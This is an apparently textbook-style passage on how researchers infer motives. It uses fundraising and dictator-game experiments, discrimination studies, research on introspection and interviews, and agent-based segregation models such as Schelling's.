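DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated, in dollars, how unpleasant it is to refuse. They needed to know how strongly money draws people to the door, so in 2008 and 2009 they visited another 11,900 households to ask people to complete a survey. They varied the survey's length and payment (nothing, $5 or $10), and announced some visits with flyers. From all of these visits, they estimated that 34 per cent of households had noticed and remembered the flyer. Among those households, making a visit worth one dollar less reduced the chance of opening the door by 4 percentage points.

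Suppose refusing the hospital feels as bad as losing $3.75. At 4 percentage points per dollar, someone who has noticed the flyer and expects to refuse is then 3.75 × 4 = 15 points less likely to open the door. Since only 34 per cent noticed it, the average fall among people who would refuse is 0.34 × 15 = 5.1 points. Some generous people make sure they are at home, so the model predicts an overall fall of 3.8 points for the hospital, close to the 4.0 the researchers observed.

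The researchers searched for the costs of refusing that best matched all their data. The data included a cluster of $10 gifts, and the researchers assumed that giving $10 was enough to remove any discomfort. The best match was $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane centre. A model in which refusing costs nothing fitted more than four times worse.

The exact figure depends on the assumption about how generosity varies between people. The $3.75 estimate assumes a bell curve cut off at zero. A log-normal curve fits the data almost equally well and gives $2.42, while an exponential curve fits slightly worse and gives $5.00. The data are therefore good evidence that refusing has a cost, but not of how large it is.

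Of every 100 households that the hospital's fundraisers visit without warning, about 41 open the door and 34 of those refuse to give, suffering discomfort equivalent to losing roughly $128 in total. Some donors are also unhappy because they give more than they would like. Willing donors' satisfaction offsets only part of these losses, so households are worse off by an estimated $110 overall. The hospital receives $72, or $24 after paying the fundraisers. Unless it does a great deal of good with that $24, the visits do more harm than good. With the box, the estimated loss falls to $56 and the hospital keeps $29, partly because fundraisers can skip some houses.

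### Other effects of a flyer

This reasoning assumes that a flyer only gives people a chance to seek or avoid the visit. But the flyer might also annoy them, remind them to have cash ready, or change what they think of the charity.

Annoyance is unlikely to be the main explanation, because people responded to what the flyer announced. In the 2009 survey visits, 39 per cent of households opened the door after a flyer for an unpaid five-minute survey, and 44 per cent did when the flyer offered $10 for it.

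An effect on the charities' reputation is harder to rule out. DellaVigna and colleagues argue that if the flyer with the box had made the charities look worse, large gifts should have fallen along with small ones, and large gifts did not fall. But only about 2 per cent of households gave more than $10, so the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fall of almost half in these larger gifts.

Comparing the two flyers avoids some of these problems, since both inform and remind people in much the same way. Giving was 1.8 points lower with the box than with the simple flyer. But the box may also have suggested that it was acceptable to avoid a fundraiser. If so, it reduced the social pressure as well as making it easier to escape, and the estimated cost of refusing would be wrong.

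Some people may like the hospital but dislike talking to strangers on the doorstep. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that such people would have donated by post, and only one household did, giving $25. But they explain why almost nobody donated by post by assuming in their own model that people get no satisfaction from giving that way. If that is true, such people wouldn't have sent anything either. This problem matters less for the conclusion about welfare, because these people would also rather not have had a visit.

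### Paying to leave quietly

Laboratory experiments can control such side effects more tightly. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave students $10 each to divide with an anonymous student in the same room. After these students had decided on a split, but before the other student knew about it, the researchers unexpectedly offered to let them take $9 and leave. The other student would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

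Someone who cares only about how much money each student ends up with should refuse the offer. A selfish person does better by keeping all $10, and a generous one can keep $9 and give the other student $1. Yet 11 of 40 students accepted in the first study, and 9 of 21 did when the researchers repeated it. Of the 43 students who had decided to give something, 17 took back their gift and left.

These students may have wanted to escape responsibility, preferred a situation with no choice to make, or thought that the researchers expected some people to accept. To test these explanations, Dana and colleagues ran a private version in which the other student received any gift as an extra payment with a thank-you note, and never learned that someone had chosen the amount. All three explanations apply equally to this version, but only 1 of 24 students left, so those who left the original game seem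 to have cared what the other student would think. In the private version, 13 of the 24 still gave something, which suggests that some people give without anyone expecting it.

Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for people who care about expectations:

satisfaction = money kept − *k* × (difference between the gift and what the other person expects)

Here *k* measures how much a person minds giving less than the other student expects. Suppose the other student would expect $5. If *k* is 2, giving nothing is worth 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and giving $5 is worth 5, so this person gives $5 if they can't leave. Leaving is worth 9, because a student who doesn't know about the money doesn't expect any. If *k* is 0.5, giving nothing is worth 7.5, which is more than giving $5 but less than leaving. This may explain why 3 of the 18 students who had kept all the money also paid a dollar to leave.

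The formula can't explain the 26 students who stayed and gave, because it implies that anyone who gives more than a dollar would rather leave. Those who stayed may have cared about the other student or been embarrassed to take back a gift in front of the researchers.

### Dislike, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs

A randomised experiment can show what people respond to without revealing their motives. Economists studying discrimination often send employers identical applications under names that suggest different groups. If employers reply less often to one group, the names must have caused the difference. The employers may dislike the group (taste-based discrimination), or they may judge each applicant partly by their beliefs, accurate or mistaken, about the group's average productivity (statistical discrimination).

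Most research on discrimination has ignored mistaken beliefs. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 studies of discrimination from ten economics journals. Of these, 49 tested whether taste or belief was responsible, but only seven tested whether beliefs were wrong. Researchers often compare employers' decisions with the groups' actual productivity. If employers treat two equally productive groups differently, researchers conclude that the employers dislike one of them. This conclusion is justified only if the employers know the groups are equally productive.

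Bohren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of hiring. An employer sees each applicant's test score, which is an imperfect guide to productivity, so the employer estimates productivity by giving the score a weight of 0.8 and the believed average of the applicant's group a weight of 0.2. Group A has an average of 5, and the employer hires its members if their estimated productivity is at least 6. They therefore need a score of at least 6.25, since 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. Members of group B need at least 6.75.

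Suppose a researcher knows that group B's true average is 4.5 and assumes that the employer knows it too. A score of 6.75 then implies an estimated productivity of 0.8 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 6.3. The employer seems to require 6.3 from group B and only 6 from group A, which looks like dislike of group B. But if the employer wrongly believes that group B's average is 3, the estimate is 0.8 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 3 = 6. The employer then requires 6 from both groups, and the mistaken belief explains all of the unequal treatment.

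| Employer's belief about B's average | Productivity demanded from B (A: 6) | Score B needs now | Score B needs if the employer learns the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (accurate) | 6.3 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 3 (too low) | 6.0 | 6.75 | 6.38 |
| 5 (too high) | 6.4 | 6.75 | 6.88 |

Asking employers what they believe would show which row is right. So would telling them the true average, which would change nothing in the first row, help group B in the second and harm it in the third, where employers' overestimate of the group had hidden some of their dislike. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé et al., 2025) finds a similar pattern, in which correcting employers' perceptions with better information can only help a group they had underrated and can only hurt one they had overrated.

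Bohren and colleagues tried both methods in an experiment. Participants playing workers answered questions. Others, playing employers, saw profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave the worker's country, gender and age, along with details such as favourite drinks, but not how well the worker had done. Employers earned more from hiring workers who had answered more questions correctly.

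Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, if anything. When Bohren and colleagues asked, employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap. A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would conclude instead that they disliked Americans. Employers also offered women less than men, but the gap was much smaller than the real difference in performance. They had underestimated how much better the men had done. If their beliefs were assumed to be accurate, the small gap would look like a dislike of men.

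The researchers then told employers the true averages and asked them to make wage offers to 10 more workers. The offers moved in the direction expected if employers were correcting their mistakes.

Bohren and colleagues suggest that information can also distinguish an honest mistake from a belief that people hold because they dislike a group. Employers who are honestly mistaken should change their offers when they receive accurate information, while those whose belief comes from dislike probably won't. A change is fairly good evidence of an honest mistake, although some employers may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. A refusal to change is harder to interpret. Ruzzier and Woo (2023) study employers who have incorrect beliefs and also confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks. Such an employer could resist accurate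 information without disliking anyone.

Researchers who can't ask employers about their beliefs can vary how much employers know about each worker. An employer who sees five customer reviews of a worker instead of one has less need to rely on the group's average, so beliefs about the group should affect the decision less, while dislike of the group remains. Bohren and colleagues prove that comparing the two cases identifies how much of the discrimination comes from preferences. The extra information must be of the same kind, because an employer may think reviews are a better guide for one group and exam results for another.

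### From groups to individuals

The fundraising experiment can be used to estimate a minimum share of reluctant donors, but it can't show whether a particular person who gave $5 to an unannounced fundraiser was generous or reluctant. The box reduced giving from 6.3 per cent of households to about 4.3 per cent. If that estimate is right, at least three in ten of those who give to an unannounced fundraiser would not have given with the box. The true share of reluctant donors may be larger, because most households didn't notice the flyer and because the box may have drawn in some new donors.

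A ticked box is more informative about a particular household, but it is still ambiguous. About 12 per cent of the hospital's households ticked it, far more than the fall in giving, so most of them would probably have given nothing anyway. Some may have ticked it for a reason unrelated to giving, such as a sleeping baby.

One person can also have both motives. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit. That leaves about a quarter who would have given something freely, but felt pressed to give more than they wanted and would rather not have met the fundraiser.

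The laboratory game provides better evidence about individuals because each student makes two choices. Someone who decides to give $5 and then takes $9 to leave unnoticed shows that the gift depended on the other student knowing about the game. Klinowski later used a similar game to measure how reluctant each participant was to give. But each measurement covers only one occasion, and the same person might give gladly to a friend or to a charity they chose themselves.

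### From one setting to another

The mix of motives can change within months. In September and October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, people gave much less at the door, and the simple flyer slightly raised giving instead of leaving it unchanged. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that refusing had become easier because people could say times were hard, but there were too few visits in those months to be sure.

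The results may not hold in all other settings. The researchers left out houses with signs telling fundraisers to keep away, whose residents may dislike such visits most. They expect similar results for other high-pressure appeals, such as telephone campaigns and charity auctions, but not for letters, which are easier to ignore. They also warn that people may have different motives for their main donations. In their survey, people recalled giving an average of $26 at the door over the past year, and several times as much by post. The results therefore don't show that half of all charitable giving is reluctant.

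An experimental design that separates two motives in one setting may not separate them in another. Suppose a health programme like Kilkari sent women a text message the day before each call, naming the caller and the hour. A woman who shares a phone could arrange to have it at that time, so she would answer more often. A woman who distrusts unknown callers might also answer more often, because she would know who was calling. If more women answered, staff couldn't tell whether the messages had improved access to phones or reduced distrust. To find out, they could send some women only the caller's name and others only the hour.

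## What people's own accounts of their reasons add

Researchers can also ask people why they acted as they did. A woman who missed a health call may know that her husband had the phone that morning, but a trial of call times could not establish why she in particular missed it. However, people can be wrong about their own reasons, and people who know their reasons may prefer to give different ones. How far to trust an answer depends on what the researcher asks, and when and where they ask it.

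### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one experiment, they pretended to run a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

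Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by asking themselves what would be a plausible reason for preferring some stockings, without looking inward at all. The knit is a plausible reason, unlike the position on a table.

People can be just as wrong about why they did nothing. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure, the less likely any one of them is to help. Their participants always denied that the presence of others had affected them, no matter how the researchers asked. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that other people's presence would make no difference.

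If people are guessing at plausible reasons, an outsider should guess just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application to a crisis centre. The researchers had varied five things, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each of the five had influenced each rating. For intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, but for the other ratings the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. Observers who had never seen the application were as accurate as the women on all four ratings.

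Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an account shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger knows why they dislike that stranger. A woman whose husband has taken the phone to work is in much the same position. A teenager who deletes a post could more easily be mistaken about why, for instance if a bad mood influenced the decision more than the thought of the audience did.

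These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Each correlation in the job-application study uses only five pairs of averages, so it cannot show how well any one woman knew what had influenced her judgment.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Suppose a shopper examines pairs of stockings from left to right and chooses the last because it feels softest. "It felt softest" is then a true account of the decision, even if the pair's position caused the feeling. This seems a fair defence of the shopper, but a shopkeeper still couldn't use the answer to predict what would happen if the stockings changed places.

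### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect false reasons in individuals. The experimenters showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

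Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 noticed 46 of their 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Adding the switches they identified in an interview afterwards, including doubtful cases, brings the total to no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a switch if it had happened.

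Most participants therefore explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen. One praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so the original reason was not always lost. Hall and colleagues (2010) later switched jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple with bitter grapefruit.

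A fluent, confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person had that reason. But the similarity between the two kinds of explanation doesn't show that people routinely invent reasons for their real choices too, the more radical possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise, because true explanations can sound just like invented ones. Participants also had nothing at stake in which stranger's face they preferred. An employee who decided after a sleepless night not to report a manager would presumably notice if someone thanked them for the report.

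### Reasons that a setting accepts

Even people who know their reasons have to put them into words for somebody. The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940), in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, argued that researchers should study how people use talk about motives with one another, instead of treating it as a report on a private state. When someone questions an action, the person who did it offers a motive that the questioner will accept, and the acceptable motives vary by setting. An employee who kept quiet at a meeting might tell the manager that there was nothing to add, and tell a friend that speaking up was too risky without savings.

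Mills thought these vocabularies also shape what people do, because people consider in advance how they could justify an action. If a company respects objections made on behalf of clients, an employee who can say "I was thinking of the client" may speak up, while one who merely dislikes the plan keeps quiet. The stated motive helps predict behaviour at that company even if it wasn't what first moved the employee, but it would be a poor guide to the same person's behaviour elsewhere.

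*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) describes a small community in Kansas whose residents said in public that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town dry, although many of them drank moderately at home. Charles Warriner, the sociologist who studied them in the 1950s, didn't think they were lying. He thought they sincerely wanted their public conduct to follow the community's rules, and that their statements honestly expressed that wish.

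Researchers who accept Mills's argument may stop looking for the motive behind what people say. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) traces sociologists' neglect of motive to such a shift, from studying what an action means to the person, as Weber did, to studying what people say about it. A researcher can at least test how much the setting matters by asking the same question in several settings. If an employee gives one reason to the manager and another in an anonymous questionnaire, the setting probably influenced at least one answer. If the answers agree, the manager's presence is unlikely to explain them, although the employee may still be mistaken.

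### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might report their reasons more accurately if researchers interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them to pay attention to it. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made timing central to their theory of verbal reports. They argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, and that saying these thoughts aloud slows a task down without changing how people do it. Explaining the thoughts is different, because people then have to work out a cause they may never have thought of.

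Suppose two people multiply 36 by 24 and both get 864. One mutters "36 times 4 is 144, 36 times 20 is 720", and the other mutters "36 times 25 is 900, take away 36". We can tell from the muttering, but not from the answer, that they used different methods. If a researcher later asks the second person why they used a shortcut, they may reply that they have always been good with numbers. This explanation is their theory about themselves, and it may be wrong.

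| What the researcher asks | What the answer can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever goes through your mind," during the task | Which considerations the person attended to, and in what order | Habits and snap judgements leave little to report, and the person may hold back embarrassing thoughts |
| "What were you thinking just then?" immediately after a short task | Much the same, while the memory is fresh | The person forgets some thoughts and fills the gaps |
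| "Why did you do it?" at a later time | Noticeable causes, and facts that only the person knows | The person gives a plausible or acceptable reason instead of the real one |

Thinking aloud would not have revealed why the shoppers chose the stockings they did, because they were not thinking about the stockings' position. It would work better for a teenager who worries about who will see a post, because that worry is conscious. However, a researcher who listens while the teenager writes becomes part of the audience.

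When a researcher can only ask about an action afterwards, questions about facts are safer than questions about causes. A woman can answer "Who had the phone at nine this morning?" from memory, but "Why didn't you answer?" may also lead her to construct an explanation.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how accurately people can report their reasons when told beforehand to pay attention to how they choose. Participants made a series of choices between homes to rent, then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, such as size or location. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting a model to the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80, and 0.86 in a repeat of the study. It was 0.57 in a version with films. After reading a description of the rental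 study, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

Participants might have worked out the weights by looking back at their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. The participants therefore met the standard Nisbett and Wilson had set.

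They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified which of six methods best fitted their choices, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence that people can know what they weighed when they made a deliberate choice and expected to reflect on it. It is weaker evidence about their motives. Someone may know that location mattered most to them without knowing whether they wanted to be near their mother or to impress their colleagues.

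### What people say and what they do

Sociologists have argued about whether interviews can explain behaviour at all. In the early 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests. About half replied, and only one said yes.

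Jerolmack and Khan use this study to illustrate what they call the attitudinal fallacy, the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say. The error can go in either direction. LaPiere's proprietors sounded more prejudiced than they had acted, while the employers Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian studied sounded less so. Their survey answers implied that they would call back about 62 per cent of black applicants with a criminal record, but when such men applied in person, they called back about 15 per cent. A researcher therefore cannot predict what people do by adjusting what they say by a fixed amount.

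People sometimes seem to answer a different question from the one they heard. One researcher saw that factory workers attended fewer union meetings than they reported. He suspected they had told him how often they pictured themselves attending, or how often they ought to attend.

Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events, and that voters' stated intentions usually predict their votes well. But they argue that sociologists who want to explain action should observe it. They think ethnographers, who watch people in everyday life and also talk to them, are better placed to infer motives than researchers who rely on talk alone.

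LaPiere's study is good evidence against using a questionnaire to predict whether a hotel will turn someone away, but much weaker evidence about why the hotels accepted the couple. A clerk may have had no objection to them, needed the money or dreaded a scene in the lobby. The white professor travelling with them may also have made a difference. If clerks disliked Chinese guests but disliked refusing people to their faces even more, the later questionnaire answers reflected their feelings better than their behaviour did. And the person who answered the questionnaire may not have been the clerk at the desk.

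Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, call it naive to think that observing a situation is enough to know why people acted as they did. They find the question of whether attitudes match behaviour too narrow, because interviews can also reveal how people classify one another, what they feel and what kind of life they imagine for themselves. Interviewers can also choose whom to compare, as Swidler did when she interviewed middle-class Americans who had stayed married and others who had divorced, to learn whether disappointment changes what people believe about love. For behaviour that researchers can rarely observe, such as condom use, an interview may be the best method available. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, notes another reply to Jerolmack and Khan, that talking is itself a kind of action.

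Stephen Vaisey defended surveys in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014). He had earlier surveyed American teenagers about how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. They chose from a short list that included doing what would make them happy and doing what God or scripture says. Many teenagers could say little about their moral reasoning in interviews, but their choice from the list helped to predict their behaviour more than two years later. People may therefore recognise a reason they cannot put into words. However, the teenagers reported the later behaviour themselves, and a successful prediction doesn't prove that the chosen reason caused the behaviour. Religious teenagers, for example, may drink less because their friends drink less.

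Neither side shows that its method is enough on its own to establish a motive. An observer at the hotel desk knows what the clerk did but has to infer why. If the clerk gives a reason in an interview, the interviewer still has to infer whether that reason affected what the clerk did that day.

### Search records and response times

Researchers can also record how a person reached a decision without asking for an explanation. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (2001), Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta had participants play 18 games in which each player's payoff depended on what both players chose. The computer hid the payoffs in boxes, which participants could open one at a time and as often as they liked, and recorded which boxes they opened and in what order.

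The following made-up game shows what such a record can add. You choose a row, and the other player chooses a column at the same time.

| | Other player chooses Left | Other player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Top | You get 8, they get 5 | You get 6, they get 4 |
| You choose Bottom | You get 3, they get 7 | You get 9, they get 2 |

One player ignores the opponent's payoffs and averages their own. Top is worth (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 and Bottom is worth (3 + 9) / 2 = 6, so this player chooses Top. A more strategic player notices that Left pays the opponent more in both rows, expects Left, and chooses Top to get 8 instead of 3. Both choose Top, but the first player needs to open only the four boxes with their own payoffs, while the strategic player must also open the opponent's. If the opponent's payoffs in the two columns were swapped, the strategic player would expect Right and switch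 to Bottom, while the player who averages would stay with Top.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared participants' choices and searches with nine strategies, including these two. Adding the search records to the choices raised their estimate of how many participants were averaging their own payoffs.

A box that stays closed is more informative than one that a player opens, because players can't use a number they haven't seen, but they may open a box out of curiosity and ignore what they find. Interest in the other player's payoffs doesn't reveal a motive either. A generous player who wants the largest combined payoff would also open all the boxes and choose Top, hoping for 8 + 5 = 13. The order of search offers a clue, because the generous player has to add the two payoffs in each cell, while the strategic player has to compare the other player's payoffs across columns. This clue isn't conclusive,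 since people can think about the payoffs in a different order from the one in which they looked at them.

Decision times can also distinguish processes that lead to the same choices. In one family of models, a person gathers evidence for each option until one option has enough. Sullivan and Huettel (2021) explain that such models can distinguish a bias towards one option from a willingness to decide on less evidence. Suppose two people each refuse eight petitions out of ten. If one leans towards refusing before hearing the request, they should refuse quickly and sign slowly. If the other is in a hurry, they should do both quickly.

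Response times are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Someone who hesitates before telling an interviewer that they support the government may be deciding whether to lie, may never have thought about the question, or may not have heard it properly.

### Combining evidence with different errors

A stated reason is more evidence, and it is most useful alongside evidence with different sources of error. Suppose 200 women have missed a health call. Half had no phone at that hour, and half distrusted the caller. An interviewer asks each woman why she missed it. Of the 100 without a phone, 90 say a relative had it. But 40 of the 100 who distrusted the caller say the same, because it is a polite excuse. If a woman gives this answer, the chance that it is true is 90 out of 130, or 69 per cent.

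A second interviewer may learn nothing new. If the women who made the excuse repeat it, all 130 will give the same answer as before and the chance will still be 69 per cent.

The call log can add more, because politeness to an interviewer doesn't affect it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the women without a phone during the day answer calls only in the evening, compared with 15 per cent of those who distrust the caller. Of the 130 women who said that a relative had the phone, this pattern would appear in 54 of the 90 who told the truth and 6 of the 40 who didn't. A woman who gave that answer and shows the pattern therefore has a 90 per cent chance (54 out of 60) of having lacked a phone. Without the pattern, the chance is 51 per cent (36 out of 70), and her answer has lost nearly all its value as evidence.

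The calculation assumes that women who make polite excuses are no more likely than other distrustful women to answer in the evening, which could be wrong. A woman who wants to seem cooperative might tell the interviewer that her husband had the phone, and also pick up in the evening because he is at home and expects her to. Her answer and her call log would then agree, but both would be misleading for the same reason.

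Ahmed and Sil (2012), in *When Multi-Method Research Subverts Methodological Pluralism*, warn against the view that combining methods is best practice because it reduces the weaknesses of each. One risk is that the methods address different questions. A woman may be explaining why she missed this morning's call, while the log records her habits over several months. Her explanation could be true of this morning even if she usually ignores the calls because she distrusts them.

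## Agent-based models: the right pattern from different rules

Researchers can also start from motives instead of behaviour. In an agent-based model, they simulate many individuals who follow rules based on certain wants and fears, and see what collective pattern results. Different rules can produce the same pattern, so a model that reproduces a real one, such as a segregated city, shows only that real people might follow its rules.

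### Schelling's board

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, described a model that anyone can run with coins and squared paper. He scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 208 squares. Each counter stands for a person who wants at least half of their neighbours, meaning the people on the eight surrounding squares, to share their colour. The model runs as follows:

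1. Find everyone who has too few neighbours of their own colour. At the start there were 43 such people.
2. Move each of them in turn to the nearest empty square that satisfies them.
3. Repeat this with anyone whom the moves have made discontented, until nobody wants to move.

At the start, about half of the average person's neighbours shared their colour. By the end of one run, about four fifths did, although nobody had asked for more than half. A regular chequered pattern would have satisfied everyone, but the moves didn't produce one. When someone leaves a mixed area, the people of their colour who remain lose a similar neighbour, and some of them may then want to leave too. Where the person arrives, people of the other colour gain a different-coloured neighbour, which may push some of them out.

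Schelling's model shows that a mild preference can be enough to divide a city, even without strong prejudice. A visitor who saw only the final board might think that the two groups hated each other. Schelling concluded that we usually cannot infer motives from collective patterns.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

The modeller Joshua Epstein has a motto for explanation: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." By this standard, a researcher explaining segregation must show how people with limited information and ordinary powers of reasoning could produce it within a realistic time. An equation that predicts a city's segregation from its average income would not meet the standard, because it doesn't represent individual people.

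Epstein (2023) argues in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that growing a pattern is not enough to explain it, although readers often take the motto to mean that it is. A perfect recording of a soprano sounds just like her, but a listener can't learn from it how vocal cords work. Similarly, a model may grow the right pattern from absurd rules. Epstein regards a model that grows the pattern as a candidate explanation, and thinks researchers need evidence about individuals to choose between candidates.

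Explaining a pattern may not require growing it in a simulation. A historian who found a written agreement among landlords to refuse black tenants would have explained much of a city's segregation without running one. Epstein could reply that the agreement is itself a rule for agents, and that a simulation would show whether it was enough to produce the whole pattern.

In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) found that very different preferences can lead to the same segregation. They ran the model 1,000 times for each of several preferences, on a small board with ten people of each colour. When people were content anywhere they weren't outnumbered, much as in Schelling's model, 91 per cent of runs ended in complete segregation. They then simulated people who like an evenly mixed neighbourhood best but would still rather live entirely among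 their own colour than be outnumbered, and 98 per cent of runs ended in complete segregation.

The outcome was quite different when people wanted an even mix and disliked being in a large majority as much as being in a small minority. They formed about five separate clusters on average, compared with two under complete segregation and almost eight under random placement. So in these simulations, teaching people to value mixed neighbourhoods would achieve nothing if they still feared being outnumbered. Removing that fear would greatly reduce segregation on a board, but not on a ring, such as a row of houses around a lake, where Pancs and Vriend proved that people with no bias towards their own colour still end up completely segregated.

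### The same map without the same preferences

People may also live apart for reasons that have little to do with whom they want as neighbours. Schelling's example was college professors, who often live near one another. The college may own housing that only its staff can rent. Professors also have similar incomes, may like living near colleagues, and hear about vacant houses from other professors.

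Suppose a town has 100 blue households and 100 green ones, and two districts, East and West, with 100 homes each. East is 80 per cent blue, which could have come about in at least four ways:

- **Preference:** Eighty households of each colour insist on living where their colour is in the majority. The other 20 take whatever is left.
- **Income:** Everyone would like to live in East, but only 80 blue households and 20 green ones can afford it.
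- **Landlords:** Everyone applies to live in East, and landlords there accept blue applicants four times as often as green ones.
- **Information:** Everyone would like to live in East, but landlords advertise only on a church noticeboard, and four in five of its readers are blue.

The table shows how blue East would be after three reforms, if landlords then chose at random among everyone who could apply and wanted to.

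| Rule behind the map | Now | After rent subsidies | After a ban on discrimination | After public advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Income | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Landlords | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Information | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

A simulation based on any of the four rules would reproduce the current map perfectly, but a council that relied on the wrong rule would spend money on a reform that changed nothing.

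In real towns, several of these processes can operate together, and one can lead to another. Schelling suggested that differences in income might first separate two groups, who would then become conscious of colour and avoid each other. Removing the income differences might then no longer bring the groups back together, so even the 50 per cent in the second row could be too optimistic.

Schelling left organised discrimination and economic differences out of his model, and accepted that both might matter more than individual choice. According to *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, the model is extremely beautiful but has "absolutely nothing to do with" how American racial segregation arose. That may be right, but the model could still help explain why segregation outlasts the laws and practices that created it. Once two groups live completely apart, nobody who dislikes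 being outnumbered wants to be the first to move into the other group's area.

### Friedman's defence and Lucas's objection

Many economists would reply that a model's assumptions needn't be realistic if its predictions are good, as Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay. He gave the example of leaves, which grow most densely on the sunny side of a tree, as if each leaf had chosen its place to get as much light as possible. Leaves don't choose where to grow, but assuming that they do correctly predicts where they will be. Friedman thought that firms similarly behave as if they were maximising profits, because firms that behave otherwise usually go out of business.

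Epstein objects that people could also arrive at the best choice by imitation or luck, so it would be just as true to say that they behave "as if" they were imitating others. He and Robert Axtell modelled the ages at which Americans retire. In the version that fitted best, 10 per cent of people calculated the ideal age, 5 per cent retired at random and 85 per cent waited until most people in their social network had retired. Friedman could accept all of this, because he was not claiming to describe how people think. He would still be satisfied with a model in which everyone calculates if it predicted retirement ages well enough.

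The difference matters once conditions change. If a gardener turned a potted tree around in August, leaves that chose their places would move to the new sunny side, but real leaves would stay on the branches where they grew. Similarly, a change in pension rules might affect Epstein's imitators only slowly, because they would wait for their friends to retire first.

Robert Lucas made this point when he warned about models fitted under an old policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect a government to do. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will buy sooner, so their response is a poor guide to the effect of a permanent credit.

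The Danish tax on new cars is a good test of the two arguments. Suppose that a new car costs 180,000 kroner including tax, and that yearly repair costs rise by 2,500 kroner with each year of the car's age. Ignoring resale, the average yearly cost of replacing a car every *T* years is:

yearly cost = price / *T* + 1,250 × *T*

This is lowest when *T* is 12, at 15,000 + 15,000 = 30,000 kroner. A household that minimises its costs will therefore replace its car every 12 years. Another household may do the same because it always has. As long as the tax stays the same, both explanations fit the records perfectly. If a tax cut reduces the price to 125,000 kroner, the first household will start replacing its car every 10 years, while the second will still wait 12.

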